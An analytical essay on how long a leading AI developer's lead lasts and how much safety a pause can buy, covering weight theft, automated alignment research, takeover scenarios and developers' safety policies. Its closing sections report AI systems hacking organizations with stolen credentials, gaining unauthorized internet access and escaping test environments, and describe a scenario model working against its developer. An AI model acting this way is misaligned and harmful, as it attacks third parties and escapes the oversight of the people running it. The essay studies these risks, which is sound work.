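Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach a similar level with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the computing power needed to a third of the leader's, a follower with a tenth of the leader's would still need more than three times what it has. The evidence for these savings is patchy because it comes from tests that measure different things, and some distilled models do well on the tests they were tuned for but worse elsewhere. A follower's model also still has to learn from its own trial and error to become good at long tasks.

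Distillation is the easiest way of catching up for the leader to control, because it works only on models that outsiders can use. The leader can keep rivals from copying its best model by keeping it in-house, but then it gives up the revenue from selling access.

### Theft of weights

Theft can wipe out a lead very quickly. A follower that steals the leader's model weights needs only enough hardware to run the model. It doesn't have to understand how the leader trained the model or pay for its own training run.

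A model's weights can fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta had already shared those weights widely, so the leak shows how easily weights spread, but not how hard it would be to steal closely guarded ones. Successful thefts might never become public, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce them.

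The atomic bomb offers a better-documented case of espionage in a technology race. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had passed on. But the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb itself, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished model.

### Bostrom's argument about openness

Bostrom's 2017 article on openness covers information that developers choose to share. If they all publish their code and discoveries, nobody can get far ahead by having better ideas. A lead would have to come from better hardware, data or skill at putting ideas to use. Bostrom therefore expected openness to make the race closer, leaving developers less room to pause or to add safeguards that reduce performance.

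He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, since more people can use and improve freely available technology, and he didn't conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness can also help outside researchers work on safety, because they can study current methods instead of guessing at them. And it makes it less likely that a small group will control advanced AI and keep the benefits to itself. A large lead makes that danger worse, even if it gives the leader more time for safety.

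Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of openness. Publishing safety techniques helps rivals to be careful without necessarily helping them to catch up, and publishing goals lets others judge whether to trust the project. He thought both were probably good. He worried mainly about publishing code and scientific discoveries, and possibly about publishing information on capabilities. He called the analysis preliminary.

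Experience since then supports part of his argument. Reasoning models spread within months even though OpenAI didn't publish the method, and would presumably have spread faster if it had. But developers with much less computing power have stayed several months behind despite everything they could read, download or distill. So openness may narrow a lead without eliminating it if the leader has far more computing power.

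### Why a pause needs security

When a leading developer pauses, its progress stops, but its secrets can still leak. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead pauses for four months to run tests. If a rival steals its weights in the first month, the lead is gone before the developer has finished half of the tests.

The same theft does less damage to a leader that continues development. If the rival needs two months to put the stolen model to use, it will still be two months behind a leader that has carried on at full speed, but it will have caught up with one that has paused.

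Slower leaks of ideas also shrink a lead. If they let the follower cover the remaining distance 1.5 times as fast, a six-month lead becomes four months. By the formula from the first section, with 12 months of work left, the largest slowdown the leader can accept without being overtaken then falls from 33% to 25%. If the leader continues to sell access to its newest model during a pause, rivals can keep distilling it the whole time. Researchers who want to keep building may also leave for a company that hasn't paused.

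A leader that plans to pause therefore has to protect its weights and methods beforehand, and perhaps also keep its newest model off the market. Complete secrecy would cause a different problem, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models a rival has no reason to slow down unless it notices that the other firm has. So the leader has to prove that it has stopped improving its system without revealing how the system works. An outside evaluator could confirm the pause without publishing technical details, but anyone given access could leak them.

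### How automated research could change the gap

AI systems that do AI research could counteract all of these factors that shrink a lead, because a developer with the best model and the most computing power can run more and better automated researchers than its rivals. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

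If the leader's research speeds up, the capability gap widens, but the lead in months grows only if the follower doesn't speed up as much once it reaches the same level. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, or 7 points on a capability scale, and then doubles the speed of its research from 14 points a year to 28. Six months later, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up, and is now 14 points behind. If the follower then doubles its speed too, the lead is still six months.

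If the follower's research also becomes twice as fast, it covers the 14 points in six months and the lead is unchanged. If the follower has less computing power and its research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, it needs eight months. The leader then has two more months for safety work, as well as a wider capability gap.

The follower could reduce this disadvantage by renting the leader's model for its own research. The leader can prevent this by keeping the model to itself, but then the public wouldn't know how large the lead was, and followers would have to guess whether they could still catch up.

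## How much safety a delay can buy

How much a pause helps depends on what the developer does with the time. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued that if superintelligence arrived later, society would have more time to solve the problems it brings.

### What a leader would do with extra months

The most obvious use of extra time is to test and repair the system the developer already has. In a procedure Anthropic describes, auditors examine the model with several methods at once, such as studying its internal workings and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant. If they see signs that it is pursuing the wrong goals, they look for the approximate cause. The developer then goes back to an earlier point in fine-tuning, the training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial training,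 and tries again. It repeats this until the auditors find nothing wrong, or changes its plan if the same failure keeps returning. The developer may also learn which training methods produce dangerous models and stop using them, a benefit that Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* emphasizes.

A leader can also improve its security. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a leading American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, its security can stop only low-priority attacks by capable hacking groups. The company is working on protection against disloyal employees and top criminal gangs, but it is far from able to keep out a hostile state. Stealing the weights of its newest model, Agent-1, could speed up China's AI research by almost 50%.

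The leader can also use a delay for alignment research on its strongest models. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, so he places much of his hope in AI systems that do the research. But he adds that even these systems need time.

Finally, the leader can look for evidence that would persuade others to slow down. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it gets there first by rushing, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country therefore has a reason to rush if it thinks its rival will, but if it thinks its rival will hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Evidence of the danger could turn a lead of a few months into a much longer joint delay if it convinces the rival, but it would do little good if the rival refuses to believe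 in the danger.

### Work that takes time however many people do it

More staff and computing power can speed up some safety work. A developer can run a thousand tests at once, or train a hundred copies of a model with different repairs. But other steps have to wait for earlier ones. A developer has to find a fault before repairing it, and train the repaired model before testing it. Researchers also need a month to see how a system behaves on a month-long project, even if they watch many copies at once.

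Suppose a safety program contains *S* months of work that must happen in sequence and *P* months that a team can divide up. With *k* times the staff and computing power, it takes

*S* + *P*/*k* months.

If *S* is 2 and *P* is 4, the program takes six months with the original resources, three months with four times as many, and just over two months with a hundred times as many. A leader that is four months ahead can finish it in time by adding resources, but a leader that is six weeks ahead can't, because the program takes more than two months however many resources it has.

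The test-and-repair procedure has the same limit. Suppose each round takes two months and has a 50% chance of fixing the problem. A developer with a six-month lead can complete two rounds, for a 75% chance of success, and still be two months ahead. Trying two repairs in a single round would give the same 75% if the attempts were independent, but they probably aren't. The developer has to choose both before learning why either one fails, so they are more likely to fail for the same reason.

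### What automated researchers can do in two days

AI systems are starting to do some of the divisible work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

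For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one by training the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They shared their code and results with each other. They weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's behavior or train on the test questions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, if a model is honest in 40% of cases and training raises this to 91%, the training has closed 51 of the missing 60 points, or 85% of the gap. They rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general abilities.

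The automated researchers improved the scores for all ten faults. For every fault, their top-ranked method also worked on a test they had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For almost all the faults, the repaired models also behaved better in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated researchers' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.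 Still, five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost only about $960 in model fees, less than eight hours of one human's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

A leader that has found a measurable fault may therefore need days rather than months to fix it. This makes a short delay more productive, but a developer in a close race could also do much of the same work without any delay. Extra months would matter more for the parts of the job that the experiment left to people, such as noticing a fault and building reliable tests for it. More than one test is needed, because methods the automated researchers tuned on a single test didn't carry over to others.

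Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults for which a test could show whether a repair worked. They note that automated research is riskier where the results have to be judged by humans, who may miss the AI's errors. Repairing a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals might be such a case. The target models were also small, with about two to seven billion parameters. In another experiment, 12 automated researchers spent a week on each of two larger models and reduced all ten faults at the same time, but Kimi K3 is almost 40 times the size of the larger one.

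Automation can also speed up capability research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that AI models now help to build their successors and raises the question of how alignment research can keep up. If AI makes both capability and safety research ten times as fast, the developer does more safety work per month but reaches dangerous capabilities in a tenth of the time. A delay changes this balance because safety work can continue while capability stands still.

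### Why a later month may be worth more

A one-month delay could allow more safety work if the leader takes it when its AI is more capable. *AI 2040*, a policy scenario from the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives some idea of how much more. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarizes the scenario's forecast of how fast AI software research would go in an unrestrained race.

| Stage in the scenario | Research speed compared with 2026 | Research done in one month, at the 2026 pace |
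|---|---|---|
| Early 2030: AI automates coding | 5 times | 5 months |
| Mid-2030: superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | About 2 years |
| Late 2030: AI outperforms top experts | 250 times | About 21 years |

If safety research sped up as much as capability research, a one-month pause in mid-2030 would be worth five times as much as one taken six months earlier. During the later pause, researchers would also be studying models that more closely resemble the dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear in weaker models, so nobody could fix them in advance.

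AI may not speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. Developers can measure capability with tests and sales, but it is harder to tell whether an AI has made real progress on its own alignment. A model that can do the most useful safety research may also be able to sabotage it.

Waiting until the last moment to pause has other drawbacks. Carlsmith mentions that more capable AI may increase the danger of engineered pandemics during the pause. Fudenberg and Koh found that a leader too far above the safety threshold may no longer be willing to stop.

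Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, and the time between useful and dangerous systems may be short. Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023) cites an analysis by Tom Davidson implying that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable systems. A leader planning to save its whole lead for that period would have to recognize it quickly.

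### The lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* shows how a leader might use such a period. OpenBrain's American rivals start 3 to 9 months behind it, and in mid-2026 the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. OpenBrain uses its own AI to speed up research. Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. Later that year, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a stronger model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, which together make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, according to the account in AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Frontiers*.

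OpenBrain then discovers that a new model, Agent-4, is working against it. The scenario has two endings. In the first, the company carries on and builds a superintelligent successor, humans stop contributing usefully to AI development, and they eventually lose control. In the second, the company slows down to build a safer system.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends its time on alignment research, with AI doing most of the thinking and all of the coding. It first builds Safer-1, which it still considers misaligned but can control because the model reasons in readable English. Humans study the experiments and argue about whether the next step is safe. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this work without AI. If OpenBrain could devote all its AI research to safety at the earlier pace, each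 month would produce about four years' worth of safety research.

OpenBrain also gets help that a leader can't count on. A commenter notes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that the US president effectively closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain more computing power for safety and removes its closest domestic rivals, so the ending doesn't show what it could have done with its original lead alone.

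The slowdown ending of AI 2027 isn't evidence that a few months would be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They based the story on about 25 role-playing exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, AI would do much less safety work each month, although OpenBrain's rivals might also take longer to catch up.

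### How much risk a slowdown might remove

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, complained that few detailed plans for the rapid arrival of advanced AI were public. *AI 2040* provides several, with numbers. Its recommended plan, Plan A, is an international agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The other plans describe what happens with less cooperation. In Plan C, the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety.

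Eli Lifland, one of the six people who wrote the scenario, estimated how long each plan would stretch the period from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. He also estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI. Hamamoto reports these figures, which are Lifland's personal judgments. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

| Plan | Length of the period | Extra time compared with D | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
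|---|---|---|---|
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | None | 25% |
| C: leading developer slows down by at least a month | 1.1 years | About 5 weeks | 40% |
| C+: domestic regulation adds at least two months | 1.5 years | 6 months | 45% |
| B: the leading country sabotages its rival to gain time | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 5 years | 72% |

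The plans differ in more than time. A developer willing to slow down probably also takes safety more seriously and puts more people and computers to work on it. Going from D to C adds about five weeks and 15 percentage points, while the next five months add only 5 points. Although this makes the earliest weeks look by far the most valuable, a leader can't infer from the difference between D and C how much five weeks would help if nothing else changed.

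Plans D and A differ even more in resources. Under Plan D, Lifland expects 200 person-years of safety research and computing equal to 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year. Plan A has a million person-years and 100 billion chip-years. Plan A's period is six times as long, but it includes 5,000 times as much human work and 200,000 times as much computing. Most of that increase comes from how the world uses the time, so a leader that only waited for five years couldn't expect the same benefit.

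Others who worked on the scenario disagree about how much a few months would achieve. In the Plan C story, the leading American company pauses just before it fully automates AI research, but the pause ends when competitors catch up. The story then follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%. As a group, they call the plan better than racing but still bad, because safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

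For Plan D, Greenblatt puts the risk at 45% and Kokotajlo at 90%. Both therefore seem to think that using up a lead would lower the risk by 20 to 25 percentage points, even though Kokotajlo considers a takeover much more likely under either plan. The comparison is rough because the Plan D figures cover many ways it could go, while the Plan C figures refer to one particular scenario.

### What waiting has to achieve

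Delay could also lead to deaths that safe superintelligence could have prevented by curing diseases and stopping wars. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive now. Bostrom concluded that even a perfectly enforced slowdown should usually last a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

A simplified version of the calculation shows what a year has to achieve. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if developers build it now, *d* the amount by which a year's delay lowers that chance, and *m* the chance of dying from something else during the year. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove this other danger. Waiting improves a person's chance of living to see it if

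(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*,

which is roughly

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*).

Carlsmith uses 0.75% for *m*, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If the risk from superintelligence is 30%, a year's delay has to lower it by about half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If the risk is 99%, a reduction of less than a hundredth of a point is enough, because people who launch now would almost certainly die anyway. How fast the risk falls is therefore the important question, as Bostrom also found.

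Carlsmith assumes a much lower background risk to humanity's survival as a whole, 0.1% a year from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. He thinks delaying at least a few years would probably be worthwhile, since the first years of safety research should easily reduce the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.1% a year. But he warns against waiting for near certainty. If the remaining risk from superintelligence were 1%, even eliminating it would justify waiting only about ten years at this background rate, or 16 months at the 0.75% rate.

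These calculations assume that everyone stops at once. A leader that slows down alone also risks letting a less careful rival overtake it, so racing companies in Gan's main scenario demand a much larger reduction in risk for each month of delay than either of Carlsmith's background rates would require.

Carlsmith also doubts that one long pause is the right model. He prefers a series of checks in which developers have to meet a safety standard before each new stage of capability. They could move on when another month of waiting no longer brought enough benefit, and relax the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. This would suit a leader that can delay for a few months, since it wouldn't have to guess which stage will require the delay.

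### Whether any lead is long enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), believe that no realistic lead would be enough. Their online answer to *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* starts from the claim that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. Solving that problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, but the first serious error with superintelligence could kill everyone, so developers can't learn from it and try again.

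Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Scientists understood the reactor well, and its operators neglected their safety manuals. AI developers have no such manual because nobody understands the inside of their systems well enough to write one, so a careful developer with six extra months would still be guessing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think it doesn't matter who wins the race, and they want everyone to stop.

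This is a serious problem for the test-and-repair procedure, which relies on developers surviving each failure and finding it in time. A method could pass every test on a controllable model and then fail on the first one too powerful to control. The experiment by Chen and colleagues can't resolve the objection either, because its automated researchers had roughly 150 attempts at a fault they could measure, on models that couldn't have done any damage.

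Those who think months matter mostly hope to have AI help with the hardest problem. Karnofsky considers it plausible that AI will surpass its supervisors before they have aligned systems of roughly human level to help them, but he had seen no reason to put the chance above 50%. If such systems come first, they could do much of the missing science. Carlsmith thinks that making automated alignment researchers safe is worth serious effort even if alignment is difficult. Kokotajlo believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his 2026 interview with the podcast *80,000 Hours*. But he doubts that the world is on course to have enough time, and with a risk estimate of 70% for Plan C, he is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Greenblatt on what a short lead can do.

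Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can do the hard parts of alignment research while it is still weak enough to control. If it can, a month with such a system might replace years of human work, and even a short lead could be valuable. If any system good enough for the job is already too dangerous to trust, using it for a few more months would add danger as well as knowledge. A leader can't be sure which is true until it has built systems close to that level. It could still use its lead to find out, provided it was prepared to stop if those systems proved too dangerous and it had evidence that would persuade its rivals to stop too.

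## What developers have promised and done

In February 2026, Anthropic promised in writing to delay dangerous AI if it is far enough ahead of its rivals, and dropped an older promise to pause even in a close race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mention rivals in their policies, but neither has promised to slow down if it has a lead. All these promises are voluntary. Several developers paused training or held back models during 2026, which gives some idea of how they act under pressure.

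### Anthropic's old and new promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level needs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what its rivals were doing. A developer that keeps such a promise accepts a safety handicap whatever the size of its lead.

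Anthropic could still avoid a pause by changing the safeguards it required. In May 2025, it decided that security at one of its safety levels no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the main dangers at that level came from users getting around the safeguards. This may have been correct, but Anthropic's unconditional promise was only as strict as the safeguards it chose to require.

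Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

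Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own promises when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organization. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its internal AI development, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and published risk reports. It expects to lead the industry in safety, but says it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

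### What Anthropic must do when it has a lead

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three situations in which the company's duties depend on its competitors. The table gives the terms in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
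| There is strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these situations is a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, so the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything in such a race. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that it remains free to pause.

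The appendix doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, its nearest competitor is eight months behind, and Anthropic considers any lead above two months significant. If it needs five months to make its safety argument, it has to wait and still finishes with a three-month lead. If it needs twelve, it has to wait only about six, until its lead has shrunk to two months, and may then go ahead without the argument. Anthropic has therefore promised to give up, at most, the part of its lead above whatever it considers significant.

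If the competitor has strong safeguards by the time it catches up, Anthropic has to match them; otherwise, Anthropic may race. These outcomes resemble the two in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the leader gained from slowing down only if both firms then paced.

The promise would restrain developers less if they all made it. If two equally advanced companies had this policy and neither could yet make a strong safety argument, neither would have to wait, because neither would have a lead or face a competitor with strong safeguards. Both could keep racing without breaking their promises.

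#### When a model counts as highly capable

The duty to use a lead for safety begins only when a model is highly capable, or about to be. Anthropic will consider a model highly capable if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost of the humans, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause.

Anthropic would recognize such an acceleration by progress at double its normal rate. In the company's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, they would make two years of gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Progress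 also has to look likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. This is close to the threshold, but Anthropic's definition covers capabilities in general, and the year-earlier pace may already have included a lot of help from AI.

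#### Who decides

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk properly and may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

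Anthropic doesn't have to wait in a close race, but the rules are stricter when competitors are an important part of its reason for going ahead. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own system adds little risk because others are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. If it also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors.

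Outsiders can criticize these decisions but not block them. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026, counting version 3.0.

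### Whether the condition is justified

The LessWrong user RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position with a hypothetical example in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In the example, the arrival of advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful developer builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does, so the careful developer would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

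The same numbers can also support a delay. Suppose waiting a few months would raise the careful developer's chance of success to 90%, provided that it still finished first, and let *q* be the chance that it would lose first place by waiting. Waiting is better if

0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q* > 0.8,

or *q* < 1/3. If waiting raised the chance of success to only 82%, *q* would have to be below about 9%.

A careful developer should therefore sometimes wait even though it might be overtaken. In the example, it could accept almost a one-in-three chance of that. Anthropic's written promise requires it to wait only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, so the promise covers far fewer delays than the argument justifies.

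The example also assumes that the careful developer has correctly identified itself as the careful one. If two companies each believe that they would succeed 80% of the time and their rival only 60%, neither will stop for the other's sake.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He considers flexibility the basic principle of the new policy, but still expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. The old promise was supposed to hold precisely when keeping it was inconvenient, but Anthropic gave it up before a reckless rival had forced the choice.

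His objection matters for other developers too. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower. Anthropic's old promise could have worked this way if rivals had believed it. The new promise gives them less reason to slow down, because they know Anthropic may speed up again once they are close behind.

The old promise was also easier for outsiders to check. They needed to know whether a model had reached a certain level and whether the safeguards were in place. Now they also need to know how close Anthropic's competitors are, which is hard to tell because companies have models they haven't released. But a company is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't require it to give up first place, and an unconditional promise that it would abandon under pressure wouldn't have made anybody safer.

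Anthropic's Dario Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He says the company would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out, or why he would then stop. thezvi also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, which would leave American companies more room for safety.

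### Rivals in other companies' policies

OpenAI's 2018 Charter addresses the opposite situation, in which a rival is ahead. OpenAI was worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

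This promise addresses the danger that a trailing company will take risks to catch up. A leader that trusted the promise could slow down without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI would decide whether the leader was careful enough to deserve help, and companies in a close race rarely consider their rivals that careful.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep stronger safeguards than the other developer. A company with a large lead could hardly use this exception, because no rival would have a comparable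 system yet.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion over adopting safeguards in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It noted that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them, so it described these as recommendations for the industry. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Policy | What rivals are doing | What the developer promises or allows itself |
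|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | None is close to a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong safety argument or its lead is no longer significant |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to artificial general intelligence | Must stop competing and help |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | One has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own safeguards, under several conditions |
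| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Others have not adopted similar safeguards | May decide not to adopt some safeguards either |

Only Anthropic's policy requires a leader to use its lead for safety. The two frameworks from 2025 cover what a developer may do if its rivals are careless. They share Anthropic's assumption that a safeguard is worth less when a competitor doesn't have it. That assumption is plausible for protection against misuse, since a criminal can switch to the less protected model, but less convincing for a system that might escape its developer's control, because each additional such system is a danger in itself.

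### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses came after AI systems had attacked real organizations during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Meta and Google.

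OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that it had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's decision followed its own incidents, so it isn't clear that either company was responding to the other's pause.

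OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning on its most capable models and internal use of them. It ended the pause on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The table compares these pauses with the releases that developers held back. Nobody published a measurement of how far ahead each developer was when it made these decisions, so most entries in the column on leads are based on Amodei's statement that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

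| Developer and date | What it gave up | How long | What prompted it | How far ahead it was | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Open-ended | The model's cyberattack skills | About two weeks, by release dates | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | The Hugging Face attack | A few months at most | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
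| Anthropic, August | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | A few months at most | OpenAI paused some training after its own incident |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security concerns | Behind the leaders | No known response |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorized internet access | A few months at most | Anthropic kept releasing models |
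| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Researchers' concerns about unauthorized behavior | A few months at most | Anthropic kept releasing models |
| Anthropic, November | Start of training for its next model, and general release of some models | At least six weeks for training | A decision to raise its standards, with no incident | A few months over American rivals, 6–12 over Chinese ones | Not yet known |

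Withholding a finished model from release affects a developer's lead differently from pausing training. The developer can still use the model for research, so its technical lead may not shrink, but it gives up revenue and may lose customers to a competitor. Anthropic, for example, earned less from Mythos Preview than it might have, but its own staff could still use the model.

The training pauses were short compared with the median lead of 90 days for record-setting models. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks (16% of that lead) and 11 days (12%), for a total of 25 days (28%). The August pause probably delayed OpenAI by less than its full length, because other kinds of research could continue. The September pause may have caused more delay per day, since OpenAI's researchers also couldn't use their best models.

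OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. Some agents had been able to leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI was therefore able to find and repair serious weaknesses in 11 days, with AI doing part of the work. The company also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, but that is its own assessment.

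### Anthropic's six-week delay

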